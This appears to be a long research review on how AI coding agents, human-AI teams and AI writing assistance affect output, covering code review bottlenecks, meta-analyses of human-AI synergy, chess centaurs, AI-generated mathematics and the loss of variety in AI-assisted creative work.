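| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and so does unlimited code, because the code's term in the formula shrinks to nothing and the human term remains. More code makes human effort more valuable. An extra 20 per cent of human effort raises output by 8 per cent when code is scarce, but by 20 per cent when there is ten times as much code.

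The equal weights are only for illustration. In Demirer and colleagues' best fit, code has a weight of 0.75 at each stage. Their formula, applied once for each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, converts code completion's 228 per cent increase in lines into a 9 per cent increase in releases, close to the 10 per cent they observed. If the model is right, even unlimited code would increase releases by only 9.5 per cent, so code completion had already produced nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

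Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice this ceiling, so they must be doing something besides supplying code, such as helping people to combine or understand changes. Demirer and colleagues draw a similar conclusion because files, commits and pull requests all rose more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code.

However, the elasticity is much less certain than a figure like 0.25 suggests. It comes from fitting two numbers to five data points for code completion, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. A different elasticity would change the exact ceilings but not the pattern of shrinking gains.

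### What happens inside companies?

Public projects are a small part of programming, and many belong to people working alone. Chen and Stratton studied private work at 718 companies that use Jellyfish, a program that tracks engineering teams' work. Their data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, project tasks and calendar meetings. They compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

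After companies adopted AI assistants, they produced 12 per cent more lines of code, 9 per cent more commits and 5 per cent more pull requests, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After they adopted agents, they produced 30 per cent more lines of code, 20 per cent more commits and 23 per cent more pull requests, all significant increases. These effects are smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a company, including people who never used the tools.

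Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed tasks and projects in Jira, a project management program. A task counts as complete once the code is in use. Both measures rose slightly after companies adopted assistants or agents, but the increases could easily be due to chance. Tasks might also have become larger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that tasks had grown.

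Agents may still have increased finished work by 5 or 10 per cent, but the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Even a 12 per cent increase would be well below the 30 per cent rise in lines of code. It is hard to tell from these figures whether agents deliver more finished work than assistants, because neither effect is distinguishable from zero.

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing gain from agents to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, describes a junior engineer whose project had only one person who could approve changes, and who could look at the engineer's work about once a week.

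The article also reports that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests had not become larger. With 23 per cent more pull requests, total requested changes would more than double. That would suggest the problem is partly that agents' drafts need more correction, which hiring more reviewers would not fix. But Pipeline Mag says some companies may have made their approval rules stricter after outages, which could also explain the increase.

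### A randomized trial with social scientists

Programming might be unusual, since agents are better at it than at most other work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial with researchers who use code to analyse data but whose finished product is a paper. The trial was based at MIT and open to applicants from third-year doctoral students to full professors. In March 2026, its organisers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. They surveyed these researchers and a control group over six months.

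The researchers with access started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit more papers to journals or post more online. They were more likely to use AI for cleaning data (34 per cent, against 25 per cent of the control group), analysing it (42 against 35) and checking whether their results held up under different assumptions (39 against 28).

The organisers also followed about 250 people who had already chosen to use coding agents. These adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and their work scored higher under automated grading. The agents may not be the cause, since productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, and the randomized comparison found no increase in papers. The same concern applies to the GitHub study, where developers also chose their tools, although that study's checks make it less serious.

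Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper. A researcher who starts a project in April might collect data over the summer, present the results in the winter and submit the paper a year later. The extra projects could therefore become extra papers in 2027, or the researchers could abandon them. The groups' use of AI also differed by only 7 to 11 percentage points on the tasks above, so the trial measures the effect of free access, and the effect of heavy agent use might be larger. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, donated the accounts, but it would not have wanted the trial to find no increase in papers.

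### Are people a scarce resource or a delay?

The early stages of work grew more than the later ones on GitHub, in companies and among social scientists. This pattern can be interpreted in two ways.

The optimistic reading for workers is that they have become the most valuable input. Somebody has to decide what to build, notice that a discount code can be used twice, and judge whether the result is good enough to release. As code becomes cheaper to produce, each hour of this work becomes more valuable, as in the formula above. If so, companies should compete harder for people with good judgement, and better coding models should barely increase releases unless people also get better at reviewing and deciding. Tools that help people review and decide would then be more valuable than tools that write more code.

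The other reading is that human involvement slows the work, and companies will remove that delay once agents can do the later stages too. If agents helped with review so much that each hour of human effort counted as five in the formula, ten times as much code would raise output to about six times its original level, rather than 1.26 times. If this reading is right, the gap between code and releases will close with each generation of tools, companies will stop reviewing most code by hand without a rise in faults, and they will eventually need fewer engineers.

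The gap we see today fits both readings, and employment data don't yet help much in choosing between them. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of people companies employed after adopting agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent for engineers.

A better test is whether stronger models lead to more finished work. In June 2026, an American export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua (2026) followed 297 of them in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, a difference not distinguishable from zero (confidence interval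 −1.4 to 4.3 points). The share didn't rise across five other model upgrades either.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that better models will soon remove the delay. Before upgrading, developers were already merging about 95 per cent of their pull requests within a week, so the share had almost no room to grow. Hua also measured the number of pull requests merged per week, which did have room to grow. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4 per cent more relative to those who did not switch models, with an interval from 4.9 per cent fewer to 10.2 per cent more. But the comparison covers only the week before and the week after each upgrade, which may be too short a time for people to start giving the new model harder jobs.

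Hua also found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 per cent were merged by the developer who wrote them and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. Slow code review by colleagues can't be what holds back projects like these. If many of the projects in Demirer and colleagues' data are similar, the limit is probably the developer's own time for testing and deciding what to make, or the lack of a reason to publish another release.

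At least one company has tried to remove the delay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a business that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12 per cent at first, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

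Whether this counts as success depends on the quality of the code, which most of these studies barely measure. Demirer and colleagues could only infer it from app ratings and downloads. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) has more direct evidence from popular public projects, where pull requests by autonomous agents contained signs of security problems no more often than those by people. The odds that a project later reversed a change varied by agent, from half the odds for human pull requests to 31 per cent above them. These figures give some support to the second reading, but people may have given the agents simple, well-specified tasks, and human reviewers may have caught the worst mistakes before merging.

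Private software is even harder to judge. Chen and Stratton can see that a company completed a task, but not whether it was worth doing. The GitHub and app-store data leave out programs that companies build only for their own staff. Agents may be most useful for these programs, because nobody has to find customers for them. At the company that doubled its output, approvals without comments could mean that the code had improved or that reviewers no longer had time to read it.

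## Does a person working with AI outperform AI working alone?

On average, a person working with AI does not outperform AI working alone. In published experiments, people do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together do worse than whichever of them is better alone. This is a concern for companies that rely on people to check agents' work. A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, and one who asks for the wrong changes makes the work worse. To find out whether a reviewer helps, a company has to compare the reviewed work with what the agent produces alone.

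### Two comparisons

The *gain over the unaided person* is how much better someone does with AI than without it. *Human-AI synergy* means that a person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the gain "human augmentation". They argue that most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams mean synergy, since without it they would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

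To pool experiments that measure different things, researchers convert each result into an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the average. Suppose people score 60 out of 100 on a test by themselves and 66 with an AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The gain over the unaided person is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6 standard deviations. Hedges' *g* also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

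That doesn't show whether there is synergy. If the AI scores 69 alone, the team is 3 points behind it, and the result is −0.3. If the AI scores 63 alone, the team beats both the person and the AI, and the result is +0.3. A study that only tests people with and without AI would report 0.6 in both cases.

The Copilot trials could not include an AI-alone group because a code-completion tool does nothing until somebody types. Agents can work alone, so trials of them can test for synergy.

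### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have published two meta-analyses on this question, each combining the results of many experiments. For the second, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, so that the results can be updated as new experiments appear.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
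| Evidence on the gain over the unaided person | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Gain over the unaided person | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Evidence on synergy | The same 370 effect sizes | 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments |
| Team compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

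In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone called the loss in the 2024 analysis "our most surprising finding". The loss has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

The comparison is slightly unfair to teams. In each experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues use the person's average or the AI's as the baseline, whichever was higher, and the higher one is more likely to have been inflated by chance. An employer also has to choose between the person and the AI before seeing the results. But this probably can't explain why teams did worse by a third of a standard deviation.

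The averages hide large differences between tasks. The 2024 analysis describes one group of researchers who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for three tasks. Teams had opposite results on two of them:

- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent.
- In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

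The same pattern held across the whole set. Teams beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. If so, improving an AI without improving its users will tend to move tasks from the group where teams do better than the AI alone, as with the birds, to the group where they do worse, as with the hotels.

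The type of task also mattered in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain itself was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), and it came from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that making something usually takes an idea, which a person may be better at, and a lot of routine filling in, which AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

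In the 2026 analysis, people alone and AI alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, while AI was clearly ahead on decisions. Equally good partners have a decent chance of achieving synergy, but the analysis doesn't show whether they did so on creation tasks. Experiments on stories and ideas give more direct evidence.

In the 2026 analysis, teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new result may only mean that such teams lose to the better partner by less, not that they beat it. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments weren't designed to isolate the effect of dividing the work, which might simply be common on tasks that suit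 teams anyway.

The 2026 analysis has other limits:

- Only about 9 per cent of its effect sizes include an AI-alone result, and the experiments that report one may be unusual. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant.
- It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.
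- Small experiments reported larger gains over the unaided person, which can happen when journals prefer impressive results.
- The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. A second AI agent agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and the disagreements were over papers it couldn't open.

In both analyses, over 90 per cent of the variation between results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance. A company deciding how to use AI should therefore test the options on its own task instead of relying on the average.

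### Why a good partner can still make things worse

Suppose an editor and an AI each estimate how many copies a novel will sell. Neither guesses too high or too low on average. With errors measured in thousands of copies, the variance (the average squared error) is 4 for the editor and 1 for the AI, so the editor typically misses by about 2,000 copies and the AI by about 1,000.

If their errors are independent, a combined estimate that gives the editor a share *w* and the AI the rest has this variance:

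*variance = 4w² + (1 − w)²*

The best weight for the editor's estimate is 20 per cent, which lowers the variance to 0.8. If the editor's estimate is 10,000 copies and the AI's is 15,000, the best combined estimate is 14,000. So even a much worse forecaster can improve the AI's estimate, as long as the AI's estimate gets most of the weight.

An editor who averages their own estimate with the AI's gets a variance of 1.25, far better than the editor's 4 but worse than the AI's 1. The meta-analyses show the same pattern. The editor sees a big improvement and has no reason to suspect that the AI would have done better alone.

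The editor doesn't have to get the weights exactly right, since any share below 40 per cent for the editor beats the AI alone. But both the margin for error and the potential gain shrink as the AI improves. If the AI's variance falls to 0.25, the editor's share must stay below about 12 per cent, and even the best weighting only reduces the variance to about 0.235.

It gets worse if the two make similar mistakes, perhaps because both rely on sales of the author's last book. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the formula becomes 3*w*² + 1:

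| Editor's share | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 per cent | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 50 per cent | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 100 per cent (editor alone) | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Now the best share for the editor is zero. The editor still knows a fair amount about novels, but none of that knowledge would improve the AI's estimate.

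### When is it best to rely on the AI alone?

People often treat two opinions based on the same evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when someone makes this mistake with an AI's advice.

One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. A single flag means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, because so many healthy people can be flagged by mistake. Two independent flags mean an 83.1 per cent chance. But if the AI had merely read the doctor's notes and repeated the doctor's conclusion, the chance would still be 6.5 per cent. A doctor who neglected this correlation would believe it was 83.1 per cent and might start treatment.

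In their general model, the evidence consists of many equally useful clues. The person has some of them, the AI has some, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who neglects the overlap counts the shared clues twice. Their average squared error is then:

*error = 1 ÷ T + 2λA ÷ T²*

*A* is the amount of evidence the AI has, *λ* is the overlap, and *T* is the sum of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what everybody knew beforehand.

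For example, suppose the person has four clues and the prior knowledge is worth another four. Half of the AI's clues are ones the person already has. Counting four clues as one unit of evidence, the errors are:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has 4 clues, 2 of them shared | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
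| AI has 6 clues, 3 of them shared | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

When the AI has four clues, the team does better than either member alone, even though the person double-counts. When it has six, the AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the clue that only the person has.

Amin and colleagues call the level at which this happens the automation threshold. In this example, it comes when the AI has about 1.4 times as much evidence as the person. If only a quarter of the AI's clues are shared, the threshold rises to about 2.6 times. If more than three-quarters are shared, teamwork is never best, so the person should work alone until the AI overtakes them, and the AI should work alone after that. A weak AI can also make people perform worse than they would without it once the overlap exceeds one half.

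A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already knows. The editor's AI might show that its estimate comes partly from the last book's sales, which the editor has seen, and partly from library reservations, which the editor hasn't. Developers could also train AI to predict what people miss instead of giving a complete answer.

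These measures raise the threshold, but the gain may be small. In the second row of the table, perfect use of the AI reduces the error only from 0.40 to 0.38, which may be worth less than the person's time costs. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found a larger gain over the unaided person when the AI gave explanations.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Their model supports this only if AI can keep acquiring evidence. A system that never examines the patient might never collect enough evidence to reach the threshold, though cameras and sensors could change that. The model also covers only one kind of mistake on one estimate, and nobody has yet used it to measure the overlap in a real profession.

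### The rise and fall of the chess centaur

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that keeps improving. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine. They drew 3–3.

Starting in 2005, "freestyle" chess tournaments let anyone enter with any combination of people and computers. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two amateurs skilled at working with chess software, won the first tournament in a major series, finishing ahead of grandmasters. People started calling such teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creature, and used them as evidence that humans would stay useful however good computers became.

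In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with engines that played alone in the same years. He used a stronger engine from 2013 to judge about 850 performances of each kind. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choice of move, 85 were by freestyle teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average. The best engine results came from test matches with more thinking time than the teams had, so the comparison is a little unfair to the teams. The results suggest that the teams had a real but already modest advantage.

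By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs. In 2017, an engine won a large freestyle tournament and the best centaur came third, although Kasparov still thought that a suitable operator could beat the top machines. Engines alone seem to have caught up sometime between about 2008 and 2017, though one tournament doesn't establish an exact date. The centaurs' lead therefore lasted roughly a decade, during which engines improved much more than people did.

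### Mathematics from a single prompt

Chess suits machines unusually well because it has fixed rules and a definite winner. Research mathematics is much more open-ended, and until recently machines seemed less likely to replace human insight there.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

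The human contribution had shrunk quickly. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a smaller set of results from August, for which the model found the arguments and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had imagined a slower change. Willison (2026) quotes a June account of Tao's "big mathematics", in which people take the creative parts of large projects and AI does most of the technical work. For the October results, the model usually also had to find the idea for the proof, which most mathematicians would call creative.

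This is strong evidence that AI can do important intellectual work without a person taking part in the steps, but weaker evidence that a person wouldn't have helped. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. Nobody has reported how many of the other 3,600 or so a mathematician working with the same model could make progress on. A mathematician might recognise a promising failure and suggest a way around the obstacle, or might steer the model towards a favourite approach that doesn't work.

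OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, as Leech and colleagues point out. A person deserves much more credit for a prompt that contains a useful hint than for one that only states the problem. One of the most impressive results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (which describe how prime numbers are spaced), didn't come from the standard procedure.

### Who chooses the problem?

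Defenders of augmentation can reply that all these tests leave out what people do best, which is setting goals and deciding how to score the results. Before the tests began, people had chosen the 4,000 problems, made the rules of chess, and decided that fake hotel reviews were worth catching. Even the "AI-alone" groups depended on those choices.

There is some evidence that people still have an advantage over AI in judging which questions are important. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that human scientists remain better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems sorted by significance, based on mathematicians' opinions.

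However, choosing goals involves several skills, and AI already has some of them. Much of the work is choosing steps towards a larger goal, such as which hypothesis to test next. King's own robot scientist, Adam, did this in the 2000s, when it formed hypotheses about yeast genes and selected experiments to distinguish between them. AI is also starting to judge which problems are worth solving. When Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among those OpenAI's model addressed, they are using an AI's ranking. Researchers could test this ability by asking people and AI to pick research questions, then having experts rate the choices years later without knowing who made them.

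Final goals are different. An AI may predict a novel's sales better than an editor, but if the editor wants to publish a book that will lose money because it deserves readers, poor sales don't make this a mistake. The AI can inform the choice or guess what the editor would choose, but the editor's values determine what counts as success. This seems like the best part of the reply because it doesn't depend on AI remaining bad at anything.

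The tests also miss rare, expensive mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Eighteen cost $100 each and two cost $10,000 each, for a total of $21,800. A supervisor who adds ten more $100 mistakes but catches one of the $10,000 mistakes reduces the total to $12,800. Accuracy falls from 98 to 97.1 per cent, so a study that measured only accuracy would count this as a failure of teamwork.

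None of this gives people a reason to take part in every step. If their advantage is in choosing goals and catching disasters, they should do those things and leave the steps to the AI whenever it is better at them. That looks more like supervising an agent than using a tool. Supervision may also take very little work. With one prompt per problem, a few people can set goals for an enormous amount of mathematics, although deciding which of the 722 papers deserve attention could occupy many more people.

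## What does AI assistance do to creative work?

AI assistance usually makes creative work somewhat better, mostly by helping less skilled creators. It also makes different people's work more alike, which readers can't see from a single story. Its effects on what writers earn and own are less clear.

### Better work from weaker writers

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports one of the first big experiments, which looked at office writing rather than art. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. The tasks included press releases, short reports and delicate emails. For the second task, a random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Other professionals graded the results without knowing who had used it.

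The control group took 27 minutes on average. People with ChatGPT finished 11 minutes sooner, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. The weaker writers' grades improved most. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so how well somebody wrote unaided no longer mattered much.

Most participants let ChatGPT do the writing. A third of those offered it said they submitted its first answer unedited. Just over half said they edited the text, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output, which the graders also marked. The study therefore found a large gain over unaided people but no sign of synergy. Noy and Zhang expected people to matter more in real jobs, because the experiment's tasks required neither precise facts nor knowledge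 of a particular company.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) tested AI as a source of ideas for human writers. Each of 293 participants wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories.

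Access to one idea raised the stories' novelty by 5.4 per cent, and access to five raised it by 8.1 per cent. Usefulness, which here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book, rose by 3.7 per cent with one idea and 9.0 per cent with five. The stories did not become funnier.

Weaker writers again gained most. Before starting, participants took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. Among people who scored low, access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 per cent and ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6 per cent. People who scored high wrote good stories with or without the ideas.

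### Pooled results

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The table gives its results in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

| Comparison | Number of results | Hedges' *g* | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people alone | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people alone | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
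| Variety of work by people with AI, compared with people alone | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

AI and people were nearly tied on average, but the results varied widely by task. AI was better by 0.86 at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, and people were better by 0.72 at creative writing. The writing studies included small models such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The average is also fragile, because a standard correction for unpublished studies moves it to 0.36 in AI's favour.

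The gain from assistance is small, and it is no longer clearly different from zero when certain studies are left out. People with no special background gained 0.65, while academics and business people showed no measurable gain. GPT-3.5 helped people more than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 performed better on its own. The experiments tested the two models with different tasks and users, so the difference may not be due to the models themselves.

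More recent evidence on stories is less favorable to human writers. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Either six different people or six copies of GPT-4 Turbo completed the stages. Readers who didn't know which stories were AI-written rated those stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35. The human writers came from an online recruitment site, so the result doesn't show how AI compares with professional novelists.

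### When AI systems work in pairs

In most experiments, researchers ask an AI for only one answer. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (August 2026), Luan, Sun and colleagues argue that this underestimates AI, since people usually improve an idea by discussing it. Their experiment covered three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive staff parties, and getting society to save water.

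In one arrangement, a GPT-4 agent proposed a solution and a second agent criticised it and scored it out of ten. The first agent then revised the solution until it got full marks, which took about four exchanges. In another, both agents proposed and criticised solutions. The researchers also collected single answers from GPT-4 and solutions from 102 pairs of people who talked in an online chatroom. Trained judges rated all 1,212 ideas.

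Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. They also beat single answers from GPT-4 on novelty in all three tasks and on creativity in two. The results for usefulness were mixed. The pairs with a separate critic produced the most useful ideas on the water problem, but neither kind of AI pair did better than people on the party problem.

This is good evidence that AI can develop ideas without a person. It doesn't settle whether AI works better alone or as an assistant, because no group of people had help from AI. (A few participants who were left without a partner worked with a chatbot, but Luan and colleagues excluded their data.) A person with GPT-4 might have done better than two copies of GPT-4, or might have accepted GPT-4's first suggestion.

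Human pairs may also be a weak baseline. Luan and colleagues point out that people in groups censor themselves, avoid disagreement and lose time coordinating, so two people working separately might have come up with something better. GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer one would probably produce better ideas in a pair, but it might also be a better assistant.

### Why better stories grow more alike

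Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people and an AI model for creative explanations of why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world was an illusion and its artist was erasing the stars, another a massive cloud, and a third aliens sucking out the stars' energy. The AI's three sample answers were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

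Any one of the AI's answers looks imaginative. The problem only appears when many people ask the same model and all get the same answer, dark matter. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

Several studies have measured the loss:

- In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to one AI idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. That sounds tiny, but the scores of unaided stories only spanned 8.1 points.
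- Holzner and colleagues' pooled loss of 0.86 comes from only six experiments. It falls to 0.66 without one outlier and is still clearly different from zero.
- *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay.
- In Li and colleagues' experiment, the all-human stories scored 0.53 for variety and the all-AI ones 0.19. Two of the AI stories, written separately, were both about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

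The pooled gain in creativity, 0.27, is measured in standard deviations of creativity scores, while the pooled loss of variety is measured in standard deviations of similarity. Subtracting one from the other therefore can't show that AI does more harm than good. How to weigh the gain against the loss is a matter of judgement and depends on the work. A company that needs one good slogan can ignore the loss of variety, but a magazine needs varied pieces to fill an issue.

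The loss also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of writers use AI, then:

*variety = (1 − x)² U + x² A + 2x(1 − x) M*

*U* is the average difference between two unaided works, *A* is the average difference between two assisted works, and *M* is the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one. Suppose that *U* is 0.5 and *M* is higher, at 0.6, because AI stories tend to differ from human ones. The table shows what happens when everyone uses the same model (*A* = 0.1) and when the AI's suggestions vary a lot (*A* = 0.45).

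| Share of writers using AI | Variety with one model | Variety with varied suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 per cent | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 50 per cent | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 80 per cent | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The first AI stories add variety because they are a new kind of story. Variety collapses later, when assisted writers are mostly competing with one another. A publisher who checked at 20 per cent AI use would find no loss of variety.

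### Can better design restore variety?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by changing both the AI's role and the models used. They collected 4,400 short stories and scientific hypotheses. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, hypotheses were more varied than those produced without AI, while stories were slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text, both were less varied. Replacing the single model with a mixture of five models and many personas (descriptions of characters for the models to adopt) increased variety in most arrangements.

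In a smaller follow-up on hypotheses, participants could choose whether to use GPT-5.4. Each arrangement had about 50 participants. The figures below include the people who chose not to use it, and 1.00 is the result for a separate group without AI.

| What the AI offered | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50 per cent | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
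| A draft to finish | 53 per cent | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67 per cent | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The arrangement that produced the most variety also produced the lowest quality. But when Nguyen and colleagues instead estimated the last row from people who had been told to use the ideas, quality was 1.05, so ideas alone probably make little difference to quality. Copying finished answers produced the best work in the least time, but also the least variety. Since each person has a good reason to copy, it is hard to protect variety by offering people a choice.

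In a second experiment, Li and colleagues placed people at one kind of stage in an otherwise automatic chain. People who wrote the plan increased variety, and the stories remained as creative as the all-AI ones. People who did the final revisions also increased variety but made the stories less creative. People who wrote or reviewed in the middle of the chain increased variety much less.

A human plan may survive AI revision because AI tends to keep what it is given. An AI coder labelled what each contributor did to the characters and events in the first experiment's stories. People often dropped them or changed them into something else, while AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated them. An AI that revises this way would probably also keep an unusual idea that a person introduced at the start.

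The two experiments use different baselines, so both could be right even though they seem to disagree about whether people should provide the ideas or the final text. Li and colleagues show that a human plan improves on a fully automatic process, but they don't show that it restores the variety of stories written entirely by people. Nguyen and colleagues show that people preserve more variety by writing the final text. If both are right, the choice depends on how much it matters that a story is slightly duller.

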